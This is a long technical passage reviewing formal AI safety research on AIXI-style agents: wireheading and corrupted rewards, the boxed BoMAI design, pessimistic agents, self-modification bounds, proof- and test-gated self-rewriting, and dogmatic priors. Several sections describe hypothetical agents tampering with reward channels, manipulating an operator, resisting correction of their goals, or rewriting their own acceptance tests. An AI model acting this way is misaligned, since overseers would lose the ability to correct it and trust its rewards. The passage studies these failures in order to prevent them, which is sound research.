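In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter treat reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. Their agent has two sets of beliefs about each state. B gives the probability of each reward the agent might receive there, and C gives the probability of each value the true utility function might assign to the state. They assume that B and C agree whenever the sensors are working. If a chess-playing agent's sensor is stuck at 1, a reward of 1 is almost certain under B, but the probability that the agent has won is normally much lower under C.

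The agent may take only actions for which B and C agree about every reward. Everitt and Hutter prove that this restriction removes the incentive to wirehead.

Estimated probabilities almost never agree exactly, so a test that required exact agreement would forbid nearly every action. If a program estimates the same 50 per cent probability twice, from 500 samples each time, the results will typically differ by two or three percentage points. A computable version therefore has to tolerate some gap, say ten points. The stuck sensor still fails this test easily, but an action that inflates the chance of reward by five points passes, and a maximiser will prefer such actions. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, the inflation can never exceed 0.1 per cycle, so the guarantee weakens in proportion to the tolerance. The guarantee fails altogether if the agent learns C from rewards that someone has already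 corrupted, because B and C may then agree on the wrong answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) deals with an agent that cannot tell which rewards are wrong. The observed reward differs from the true one in at most q states. The paper's quantilising agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is at least δ, instead of going to the best one. For the simple case in which the agent can stay in any state it likes, a theorem bounds its average loss when

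$$\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|},$$

where |S| is the number of states.

Suppose there are 100 states, one of them corrupt, and the observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then δ is 0.9 and about ten states qualify. Even if the corrupt state is among them and its true reward is 0, the agent earns at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. A maximiser would go to the corrupt state if it had the highest observed reward, and would earn nothing. With 25 corrupt states, δ falls to 0.5 and the guaranteed average to 0.25.

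Quantilisation tolerates imprecise computation fairly well. If a poor random sampler chose the corrupt state twice as often as it should, the guaranteed average would fall only from 0.81 to 0.72. But approximation errors do not turn a maximiser into a quantiliser. MC-AIXI still picks the action with the highest estimate, and it will pick a corrupt one whenever its search finds it. The quantilisation theorem also requires a fixed list of states, which AIXI's framework lacks because no history occurs twice.

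### BoMAI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) lets the agent maximise reward but changes the agent's circumstances. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. It maximises only the current episode's reward, and opening the door ends the episode. A plan to gain power in the outside world would therefore succeed too late to increase that reward. BoMAI can still influence the operator inside the room, and has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

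At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks its most probable world-model and plans the best episode according to that model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, with a probability that depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the limit BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never calls on the mentor. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy have nonzero prior weight, which requires model classes far too large for any real computer.

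The safety proof has to address the possibility that BoMAI will model its reward as whatever the computer's memory ends up containing. The computer stores the operator's rewards there, so if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the intended one. It could give BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into arranging some tampering after leaving the room.

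Evidence cannot distinguish these hypotheses, so the agent has to rely on its prior to favor one over another. Each world-model has ℓ cells of memory for computing what happens during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1, so models with more cells get less weight. A model that simulates the outside world during an episode must use some of its cells to do so, whereas the intended model can wait until the episode ends.

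Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model.

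The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues took ten tasks from a public leaderboard and found the smallest network among the better-performing entries for each. These networks were 8 to 24 units wide for tasks with two to four state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for two tasks with 24 state variables. Cohen and colleagues present this only as a sign that experiments can test the assumption. The assumption concerns the least memory that could be enough for a task, and the width of a successful network only puts an upper limit on that amount.

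The theorem does not cover the period before BoMAI settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A smaller β gives less weight to harmful models that need more cells than the true one, but it may also prolong this period. If a harmful model needs ten more cells than the true one, β = 1/2 gives it about a thousandth of the true model's weight, other things being equal, and β = 1/10 gives it a ten-billionth. But if the true model needs 100 more cells than some crude and inaccurate model, the evidence has to overcome a handicap of 100 bits with β = 1/2 and 332 bits with β = 1/10.

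*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the 2019 paper, also penalizes each model for its internal states, since doubling their number is equivalent to adding a memory cell. The 2019 prior had no explicit penalty for these states. An approximation could easily miss a detail like this. In a neural network, for example, it's hard to say which memory belongs to the episode and which to the time between episodes.

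MC-AIXI, a much simpler agent than BoMAI, may not need the Space Requirements Assumption if it runs in BoMAI's room with a horizon that stops at the end of each episode, because its context trees cannot represent a hypothesis about what the computer's memory will contain later. Planning errors would reduce its reward, but would not make it value anything that happens after the episode. BoMAI's informal safety argument therefore still applies, but the formal results don't, because the true environment is outside the model class. As a result, there is no guarantee that the agent will match its mentor.

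### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects its most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β. (This β is unrelated to BoMAI's.) It judges each policy by its pessimistic value, the lowest value that any of these models assigns to it. The agent hands control to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do noticeably better, or if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero.

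Let E be an event that has not happened yet. Cohen and Hutter prove that

$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here μ_E is a world-model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is its prior weight. Because the two make the same predictions until E happens, observations before then cannot lower μ_E's weight relative to that of the true environment. As long as μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, any action that causes E has a pessimistic value of zero, even if the designers never described E or thought of it.

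This guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, whereas BoMAI's holds only eventually. The performance results still hold only in the limit, where the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The safety guarantee also requires extreme pessimism. If the prior weight on the true environment, w(μ_E), is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee needs a pessimism level of β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first and using the resulting beliefs as the new prior, which would give the true environment a much larger weight.

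Planning errors do little to weaken the guarantee. Suppose the agent accepts any action within 0.01 of the best pessimistic value. If the best available policy is worth only 0.005, the agent might cause E, which is worth 0. It can avoid this by asking the mentor whenever the best pessimistic value is 0.01 or less. Random sampling adds little danger because every future sampled from μ_E after the event has zero reward, so sampling error cannot make E look valuable.

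A version of AIXItl could also keep the guarantee if it required a proof that each program's claimed value never exceeds the pessimistic value. No program about to cause E could then claim more than zero, whatever the limits on length and time, so the agent would be safe as long as it asked the mentor whenever the highest claim was zero. But proofs about the worst case over so many models might be so hard to find that every claim stayed at zero, and the agent would then ask the mentor in every cycle.

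Restricting the model class weakens the guarantee more. The theorem needs μ_E to be in the class, and μ_E's predictions must depend on whether E has ever happened. A context tree of limited depth cannot represent this. If the agent plans only a few steps ahead, a tree that predicts zero reward while E is in the context might be enough, provided the context covers the whole horizon. The agent would also have to keep that tree under consideration. Context tree weighting averages over all trees instead of taking a minimum, and an agent that kept only its ten most probable trees would very likely drop the one it needed. Ordinary testing would not reveal the loss, because the missing tree makes no difference until the agent has a chance to cause E.

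Cohen and Hutter discuss wireheading only informally and do not claim to have settled the matter. They compare two models of reward, one in which it depends on how satisfied the operators are and another in which it depends on what someone enters at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to test the second model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent considers both models and values the takeover at no more than it would be worth under the first, which is presumably very little.

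The theorem supports this conclusion if tampering has never happened before and the class contains the corresponding μ_E. It gives no protection after even one instance of tampering, which MC-AIXI could cause by accidentally pressing a button that rewrites rewards during random exploration.

### Whether guarantees are more fragile than failures

One might expect a guarantee against tampering to be more fragile under approximation than the possibility of tampering, because an agent needs only one way to tamper. If a safety proof has four assumptions, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of surviving approximation, all four survive 41 per cent of the time. If there are three independent ways to tamper, each needing four conditions with the same chances, at least one works 79 per cent of the time.

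The weak point is the word "independently", because every way of tampering relies on the same model class, horizon and planner. An agent with a small model class and a short horizon may therefore be incapable of all three kinds of tampering, as MC-AIXI would be in BoMAI's room. Moreover, a false assumption invalidates a safety proof without giving the agent a reason to do harm.

How well a guarantee survives depends more on what kind of assumptions it needs than on how many. A sealed room works the same way whatever algorithm runs inside it. The pessimistic agent assigns E a value of zero, which leaves a margin that small planning errors do not erase. The Space Requirements Assumption is much more vulnerable because it covers every accurate model of a certain kind, and if there is even one exception, BoMAI could end up using it.

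Agents of intermediate ability probably pose the greatest risk. Their models may be rich enough to represent tampering, while their approximations are too rough to satisfy the assumptions of the proofs. MC-AIXI with short contexts falls below this range for all but the simplest kinds of tampering, and so does AIXItl at any size a computer could run. A large neural network combined with a planner might fall within it.

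## Whether an approximate agent can safely rewrite itself

An agent that can interfere with its reward signal may also be able to interfere with its own program. A self-modification is an action that changes the agent's later policy or its utility function, which scores histories much as reward does for AIXI. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents will protect their goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this claim for exact maximisers. If an agent only nearly maximises utility, this protection can weaken over time.

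### Actions that choose the next policy

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every action has one part that acts on the world and another that names the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that names its current policy stays unchanged. In a second version, the agent instead picks its next utility function and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function.

The agent can make any modification at any time, which is more than a real agent could do but makes a proof of safety stronger. The definition of self-modification is also broad enough to include a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer, because the damage changes how the rover acts afterwards. Ordinary learning doesn't count, since an agent that updates its estimates by a fixed rule follows the same policy throughout.

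The model assumes that the agent's belief and utility do not depend on the record of past modifications. The agent therefore gets no penalty for rewriting itself, and a rewrite affects the world only through the actions that follow it. Each step of delay multiplies utility by a discount factor γ below 1. Utility lies between 0 and 1 per step, so the agent's expected total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99.

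Everitt and colleagues define three ways to value an action:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\bigr]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi}\bigr]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Here u_t and π are the agent's present utility function and policy, and u_{t+1} and π_{t+1} are the ones its action installs. Each V is the value of what follows, computed the same way as its Q. A hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the new policy will do.

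Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for making legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

- The hedonistic agent submits the command, because a future in which every situation scores 1 has the highest possible value. Afterwards it has no reason to play well.
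- The ignorant agent is indifferent. It predicts that it will go on playing as before, so the command changes nothing in its calculation, and it may submit the command or not.
- The realistic agent refuses. It foresees that its future self would stop trying to win, and it counts the lost games by its present standard.

The realistic agent may still change the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. That would be wireheading, because the change alters the agent's percepts but not its utility function. Everitt and colleagues exclude wireheading from their result.

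### Why exact maximisers make only harmless changes

The main theorem assumes that the agent's initial policy exactly maximises realistic value. At every later step, the agent's current policy then chooses an action that is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but this doesn't make its actions worse by that measure.

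The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the policy running at step t is optimal under the original utility function, and consider a successor that would choose a worse action after some percept. The successor does strictly worse than the initial policy after that percept and no better after any other. Every percept has a nonzero probability, so installing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than reinstalling the initial policy. An optimal policy never chooses the option with lower expected value, so the successor it picks must also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies at step t + 1.

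This proof requires the initial policy to be exactly optimal and the agent to reject, at each step, any successor that is even slightly worse. If the agent tolerates a loss of ε, it may accept a slightly worse successor, and the next step of the proof then has no optimal policy to start from.

The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may behave badly in situations that it would never enter deliberately. This matters for an agent that sometimes acts at random, as MC-AIXI does during training, because a random action may lead to such a situation.

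Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, which are free to damage themselves. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had studied a similar model in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), the companion to their paper on the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues note that the value functions there are equivalent to the realistic one. In the delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and write the agent's program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) went further and defined a measure of intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues rules out bad successors only when the agent chooses them,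 so it does not cover changes that come from outside.

### How a small error can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens when the initial policy is only within ε of optimal at the start. Let h be the history before step t, π₁ the initial policy and π_t the policy then in charge. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^{\pi_1}(h)-V^{\pi_t}(h)\bigr]\;\le\;\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

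The left-hand side is the value the agent would gain, on average, by switching back to its initial policy at step t. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.027 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 901 | 85 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

The bound follows from the discounting. A loss of δ at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent accepts a total discounted loss of at most ε at the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). After about 917 steps, this limit reaches the largest loss possible.

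Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor γ of the bound. It has two actions, with utilities of 1 and 0. At each step it takes the good action and replaces itself with the next policy in a long series, until it reaches policies that take the bad action. With the numbers above, the agent performs perfectly for 917 steps and then earns nothing forever, yet the discounted loss measured from the first step is less than 0.01.

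A fixed policy that is ε-optimal after every history never loses more than ε, because the same policy chooses every action. Self-modification removes this guarantee, because a different policy may choose the later actions, however well the initial policy would have chosen them.

Making the planner more accurate helps little, since reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 postpones the worst possible loss by only about 458 steps. Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches its maximum by step 67.

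The bound is also an average over histories, so a particular run can go wrong much sooner. Suppose the first percept is a rare signal that appears once in 10,000 runs. The agent could install a successor that forfeits all later utility whenever the signal appears. It loses nearly 100 units of utility in those runs but less than 0.01 on average, so it is still within ε = 0.01 of optimal. Tětek and colleagues use a similar example to explain why their theorem needs the average.

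The bound grows because of discounting, which AIXI's formula does not use. With γ = 1, the same argument gives a bound of ε at every step, although Tětek and colleagues leave the undiscounted case to future work. An agent that plans to within ε of the best lifetime total would therefore be fairly safe, but it would be much harder to build than one that plans accurately over the next hundred steps.

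### Why errors of knowledge do not grow

Tětek and colleagues also consider exact maximisers with slightly wrong utility functions, beliefs or discount factors. Such an agent is perfectly rational given its mistaken knowledge, so the theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to it. Each successor is exactly optimal according to the same mistaken knowledge. The agent does as badly as a similar agent that cannot modify itself, but no worse.

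These errors can still cost a great deal from the start. The bounds for γ = 0.99 are as follows.

- If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100.
- If the probability of any set of next percepts is wrong by at most 0.01, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), which is 99.5 out of 100.
- If the correct discount factor is 0.999, the loss can be about 867 out of 1,000.

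The bound for beliefs is loose by up to a factor of 2, but the agent can actually lose about two thirds of the total. In an example from the paper, utility is 1 until the first failure and 0 afterwards. One action never fails, and the other fails 2 per cent of the time. The agent believes both fail 1 per cent of the time, so it may always choose the risky one.

Discounting also causes a loss. An agent with γ = 0.99 will accept full utility for 69 steps in exchange for none afterwards, because after discounting, those steps are worth slightly more than all later steps combined.

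Imprecise knowledge may therefore be the larger danger for an agent that runs briefly, while imprecise planning may be the larger danger for one that runs long enough to replace itself many times. Tětek and colleagues stress that their analysis covers the worst case and does not imply that every such agent will deteriorate. Their construction needs a series of successors that fail exactly when the agent gives the outcome almost no weight. A real planner's errors might be small and go in both directions, and a successor that can still plan might undo an earlier mistake.

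### Whether the ignorant theorem describes AIXItl and MC-AIXI

AIXItl and MC-AIXI as written cannot represent changes to themselves, because the rule that selects their actions lies outside the environment they act on. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents designed under this assumption are typically "ignorant".

The description fits MC-AIXI well, because in each simulated future its planner keeps choosing actions by its usual search, even after a simulated action that would in reality have destroyed the search. If two actions produce the same percepts but one of them also overwrites the planner, the context trees will predict the same rewards for both, and the choice between them will depend on sampling noise.

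Experience would not correct the mistake either. If the agent overwrites its planner and then plays badly, the trees learn that bad moves bring low rewards, but not that the overwriting led to the bad moves, because they never predict the agent's actions.

If an action damages the agent's body, for example by wearing out a motor, the agent's later choices are as good as before but have worse effects. MC-AIXI's context trees can learn this as long as some sign of the damage remains in the context. The theorem about ignorant agents therefore describes how MC-AIXI would treat changes to the program that chooses its actions, but not changes to the equipment that carries them out.

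Random exploration makes ignorance more dangerous than indifference. If one of the nine moves in tic-tac-toe had damaged the planner, MC-AIXI would have made that move about once every 15 cycles through random exploration alone, even at the end of training.

Kim and Lee's model-free agent AIQI might do better here, because the reward totals it learns include the effects of its own later behaviour. If a modification made it perform badly for a while, AIQI could learn to associate the low total with the action that caused the modification, unless the modification also stopped it from learning.

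AIXItl makes the ignorant agent's mistake even when no action can rewrite its code, because each program's claim assumes that the program will keep choosing the actions. This is how AIXItl lost its crop in the earlier example. A realistic version would have to judge each program by what AIXItl will do after following that program for one cycle.

Both agents plan with their current definition of reward, so neither is hedonistic by design. But if the chess agent's command changed the reward bits in MC-AIXI's percepts, MC-AIXI would learn to use it, just as it would learn to use the button that overwrites the reward signal. That would be wireheading, which the theorems on self-modification do not cover.

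### A realistic MC-AIXI

One could give MC-AIXI a realistic value function by letting each action also choose a successor and having the planner simulate what that successor would do. With 500 simulations per decision and a horizon of 12 steps, each simulated future contains 11 later decisions. Simulating just one level of the successor's own planning would take 500 × 11 × 500, or about 2.75 million, further simulations. A practical version would have to approximate its successors crudely, which would add another source of error.

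Sampling error alone could lead the agent to accept slightly worse successors. Suppose the present planner earns a reward of 1 in half of all cycles, and a proposed successor does so in 49 per cent. Over 12 cycles, their expected rewards differ by 0.12, while the total reward in a single sampled future has a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the agent splits 500 samples evenly between the two, the worse one will look better about 22 per cent of the time. If it gets ten independent offers like this, it will accept at least one with a probability of about 92 per cent.

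An agent that accepts some bad changes can still improve overall. By the same arithmetic, it would accept a successor that is better by the same amount about 78 per cent of the time. It therefore improves on average if more than about 22 per cent of the proposed changes are improvements. The share among random edits to a working program is probably much lower.

With 25,000 samples, the largest number in the original experiments, the agent would almost never accept the successor that is worse by 0.01 per cycle, but it would still accept one worse by 0.001 per cycle about 29 per cent of the time. More sampling reduces the size of the harmful changes the agent is likely to accept, but doesn't rule them out.

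The short horizon is a more serious defect than the noise. However much it samples, MC-AIXI cannot distinguish a successor that works perfectly for 12 cycles and then stops working from one that never fails. In the construction by Tětek and colleagues, the failure has to be 917 steps away to go undetected, but with MC-AIXI a dozen steps are enough.

A moving horizon also gives even an exact planner a reason to make harmful changes. Suppose an agent counts only rewards from the present cycle and the next. In cycle 2 it can collect a reward of 1, or wait and collect 5 in cycle 3. Without modification, it would wait. In cycle 1, however, the reward of 5 is beyond its horizon, so a realistic agent would rewrite its successor to take the 1. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues does not cover this case because the agent's preferences change as time passes. Tětek and colleagues assume exponential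 discounting partly because it keeps preferences consistent over time.

A realistic MC-AIXI might also switch off its own exploration before it understood its task. Everitt and colleagues warn that random exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. MC-AIXI depends on random moves to learn, so stopping early would prevent some accidents but could leave it with a permanently poor model.

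### Requiring a proof before each change

An agent could avoid sampling error by accepting only changes it can prove are improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that runs an initial problem-solving method alongside a search for proofs. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. It rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that the rewrite has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing the search.

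If a Gödel machine leaves its code alone, it may still find a better rewrite later, so it has to prove that making the change now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. It is a realistic agent in this respect, and it would refuse the chess agent's command for the same reason.

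Requiring proof prevents the errors that Tětek and colleagues describe, because a successor that is worse by 0.001 fails the test just as one that is worse by 10 does. However, the machine must also reject every change it cannot prove to be an improvement, including some that would be. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is useful.

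AIXItl also relies on proofs, but it only compares proven lower bounds on value, which is weaker than the Gödel machine's requirement to prove that one option is better than another. If AIXItl could choose its successors this way, it might replace a program with a value of 9 and a proven lower bound of 2 with one whose value and proven lower bound are both 3. The agent would lose 6 in value even though every proof was correct.

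A comparison can also be easier to prove than a bound. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof search. One can show that the change is worth the small effort of making it without calculating how much reward the machine will ever earn.

Schmidhuber suggests AIXItl as a possible initial program for a Gödel machine. If repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, a short proof might show that the machine should abandon AIXItl's enormous setup phase and start pressing. He adds that the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof search. This deletion is harmless according to the utility function, but it leaves the machine unable to revise its behavior, which is a problem if the utility function's designers made a mistake.

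Requiring proof raises a further difficulty when the successor also acts on proofs, because the machine has to trust conclusions that the successor hasn't reached yet. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that a system with too much power to reason about itself is inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while a system with too little can't approve even obviously good ones. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes consistency, so it doesn't settle how much a machine should trust its successors.

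### Testing changes on samples

Recent work on self-modifying systems mostly replaces proofs with statistics. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the system accepts a change only after the change passes a test on fresh data. The permitted error rate shrinks with each test, fast enough that the sum of the rates stays below a fixed limit, such as 5 per cent. The probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is therefore also below that limit, however many changes the system tries.

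Wu and colleagues' main experiment is probably the closest available evidence on sampling error in self-modification. A program repeatedly adjusted a setting of a numerical method, and the utility was the share of 36 problems that the method solved accurately enough. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes for each of two accuracy requirements. The table shows the results for the looser requirement.

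| Rule for accepting a change | Sequences with at least one bad change | Final share of problems solved | Comparisons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| Looks better on eight sampled problems | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also passes a test at a fixed 5% error rate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also passes a test under the shrinking error rates | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The program that used eight samples usually accepted at least one harmful change, but it ended up performing almost as well as the careful programs and far better than if it had never changed. The harmful changes did not accumulate. Under the stricter requirement, the program accepted no harmful changes with eight samples. These results fit the view that the bound of Tětek and colleagues is a worst case, though a program with only seven possible settings has little room to deteriorate.

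Careful testing requires many comparisons when improvements are small. According to a formula in the paper, a simple test on the tenth attempt needs up to about 370,000 comparisons to have a 90 per cent chance of accepting an improvement of one percentage point. MC-AIXI would need this much testing for each proposed successor, which is far more computation than it uses for an ordinary decision.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study language-model agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed model. Such agents learn mainly from their failures, and a change that fixes some failures may make the agent worse at tasks it used to do well. If an agent fails 20 per cent of the time and a change alters its average performance on the rest by at most 0.05, the loss in overall performance is at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.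 The change is safe to adopt if improvements on the failures add more than 0.04 to overall performance. Cai and colleagues prove that when each change passes a test of this kind, the guaranteed gains add up over the whole sequence with high probability.

The test stops being useful as the agent improves. Suppose the agent fails 10 per cent of the time, the largest allowed loss is 0.05 and measurement errors total 0.02. The test then cannot approve any candidate once average reward reaches 1 − (0.9 × 0.05) − 0.02 = 0.935. Measuring a candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest allowed, makes further improvement possible.

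Both methods use a fixed measure of performance to evaluate a change, so a small error in one step does not grow through discounting as it does in the analysis by Tětek and colleagues. Neither method can detect harm that appears only after the test, so a successor that works for 917 steps and then fails will pass every test that ends sooner.

One delayed harm of this sort is losing the ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that fits polynomials to data and raises their degree whenever this improves its immediate score. Each increase may look beneficial, but without a cap the learner can eventually fit almost any data, and a good fit no longer indicates good predictions. They prove that learning guarantees covering every possible data source still hold after self-modification only if the range of models the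 agent can reach stays bounded. They recommend capping this range as well as testing on fresh data.

This result doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues, whose realistic agent would take into account the harm of learning badly later. Wang and colleagues' learner considers only the immediate gain, and MC-AIXI is closer to that learner because its horizon is short. But MC-AIXI has some protection if the change only lets it use longer contexts, because context tree weighting gives large trees little weight.

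In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying system must also remain correctable by people. In a small experiment, they kept training a classifier beyond a set limit. Its accuracy barely changed, from 91.7 to 91.5 per cent, but the benefit of a fixed amount of corrective training fell by about 12 per cent, from 0.0050 to 0.0044. The evidence is weak because this drop is much smaller than the reported spread, which was more than 0.003 in both cases.

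Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, because it judges the new function by the old one. Making the agent a better maximiser strengthens this resistance. Approximation may weaken it, but an error large enough to make the agent accept a correction could also make it accept a harmful change.

Wang and colleagues add that a test for proposed changes gives no protection if the agent can rewrite the test. Wu and colleagues likewise keep the test, its data and its error budget out of the agent's reach. AIXItl's fixed proof search is an advantage here, although Schmidhuber criticises it because AIXItl can never improve it. On a physical computer, the proof search would remain fixed only if none of AIXItl's actions could alter the memory that stores it.

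## Bad priors, exploration and traps

The wireheading and self-modification arguments apply to agents with many different beliefs, but some of AIXI's failures come from the universal prior itself. Leike and Hutter prove that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow any given computable policy, however bad, as long as the policy keeps earning some reward. Experience may never correct the error, because the agent avoids the actions that would expose it. More exploration could expose the error, but an agent that explores thoroughly will also fall into any traps in its environment.

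### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior ξ, any computable policy π and a small threshold ε. Values here are weighted averages of future rewards, so they lie between 0 and 1.

1. Define an environment ν that produces the same percepts as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
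2. Mix ν with ξ, giving ν far more weight:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

3. Give AIXI the belief ξ′. Every environment still has some weight, so ξ′ is also a universal prior.

ν and ξ predict the same percepts while the agent follows π, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Following π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ. Any other action has a value of at most ε/(1 + ε) under ξ′, because its value is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ.

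If the agent has followed π so far and π's value under ξ is above ε, then by the theorem π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

Suppose an agent has a left and a right button, π always presses left, and ε is 0.1. The share of ν is then 10/11. Pressing right is worth 0.9 under the ordinary prior, so it is worth 0.9/11, or about 0.08, under the dogmatic prior.

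| Value of pressing left | Value of pressing right, ordinary prior | Value of pressing right, dogmatic prior | Dogmatic agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.08 | Left |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.08 | Left |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.08 | Right |

In the first two rows, the agent gives up most of the available reward forever. In the last row, it has so little to lose that it tries the right button. A single positive reward then refutes ν, and the agent believes what it would have believed under the ordinary prior. The threat deters the agent only because hell is permanent. If hell lasted one cycle, an agent with a long horizon would press right once to check.

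Leike and Hutter consider the machine behind such a prior unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the machine run an ordinary machine's programs with little extra code would do little to exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only 7 extra bits for ε = 0.01. Still, choosing such a machine by accident seems unlikely, because on a machine with no particular bias, programs that reward deviating from π should be about as short as programs that punish it. Sabotage is easier to imagine, because anyone who can choose the machine can use it to make the agent follow a policy of their choice.

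### What remains of AIXI's optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it. Given two policies, they construct an environment that leads both policies to a point where their actions differ. The environment then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever to any other agent. The second policy does worse than the first in this environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

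The Legg-Hutter score, the intelligence measure on which AIXI scores highest, weights environments by a universal prior. AIXI is therefore sure of the top score only if the agent and the score use the same prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score when the score uses an ordinary prior. The score can also use a prior under which an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest score.

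In a simple case from Leike and Hutter, the prior behind the score puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on an environment where starting with action A brings a reward of 1 forever and starting with B brings 0 forever. Any policy then scores above 0.999 if it starts with A and below 0.001 if it starts with B. An AIXI built on a different machine might well start with B and so score below 0.001.

If the prior is dogmatic, a more accurate approximation of AIXI follows π more closely, so greater accuracy is not in itself an improvement.

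### Too little exploration under an ordinary prior

An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, the value of its policy approaches the best value still achievable from its current position. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, even without a dogmatic prior.

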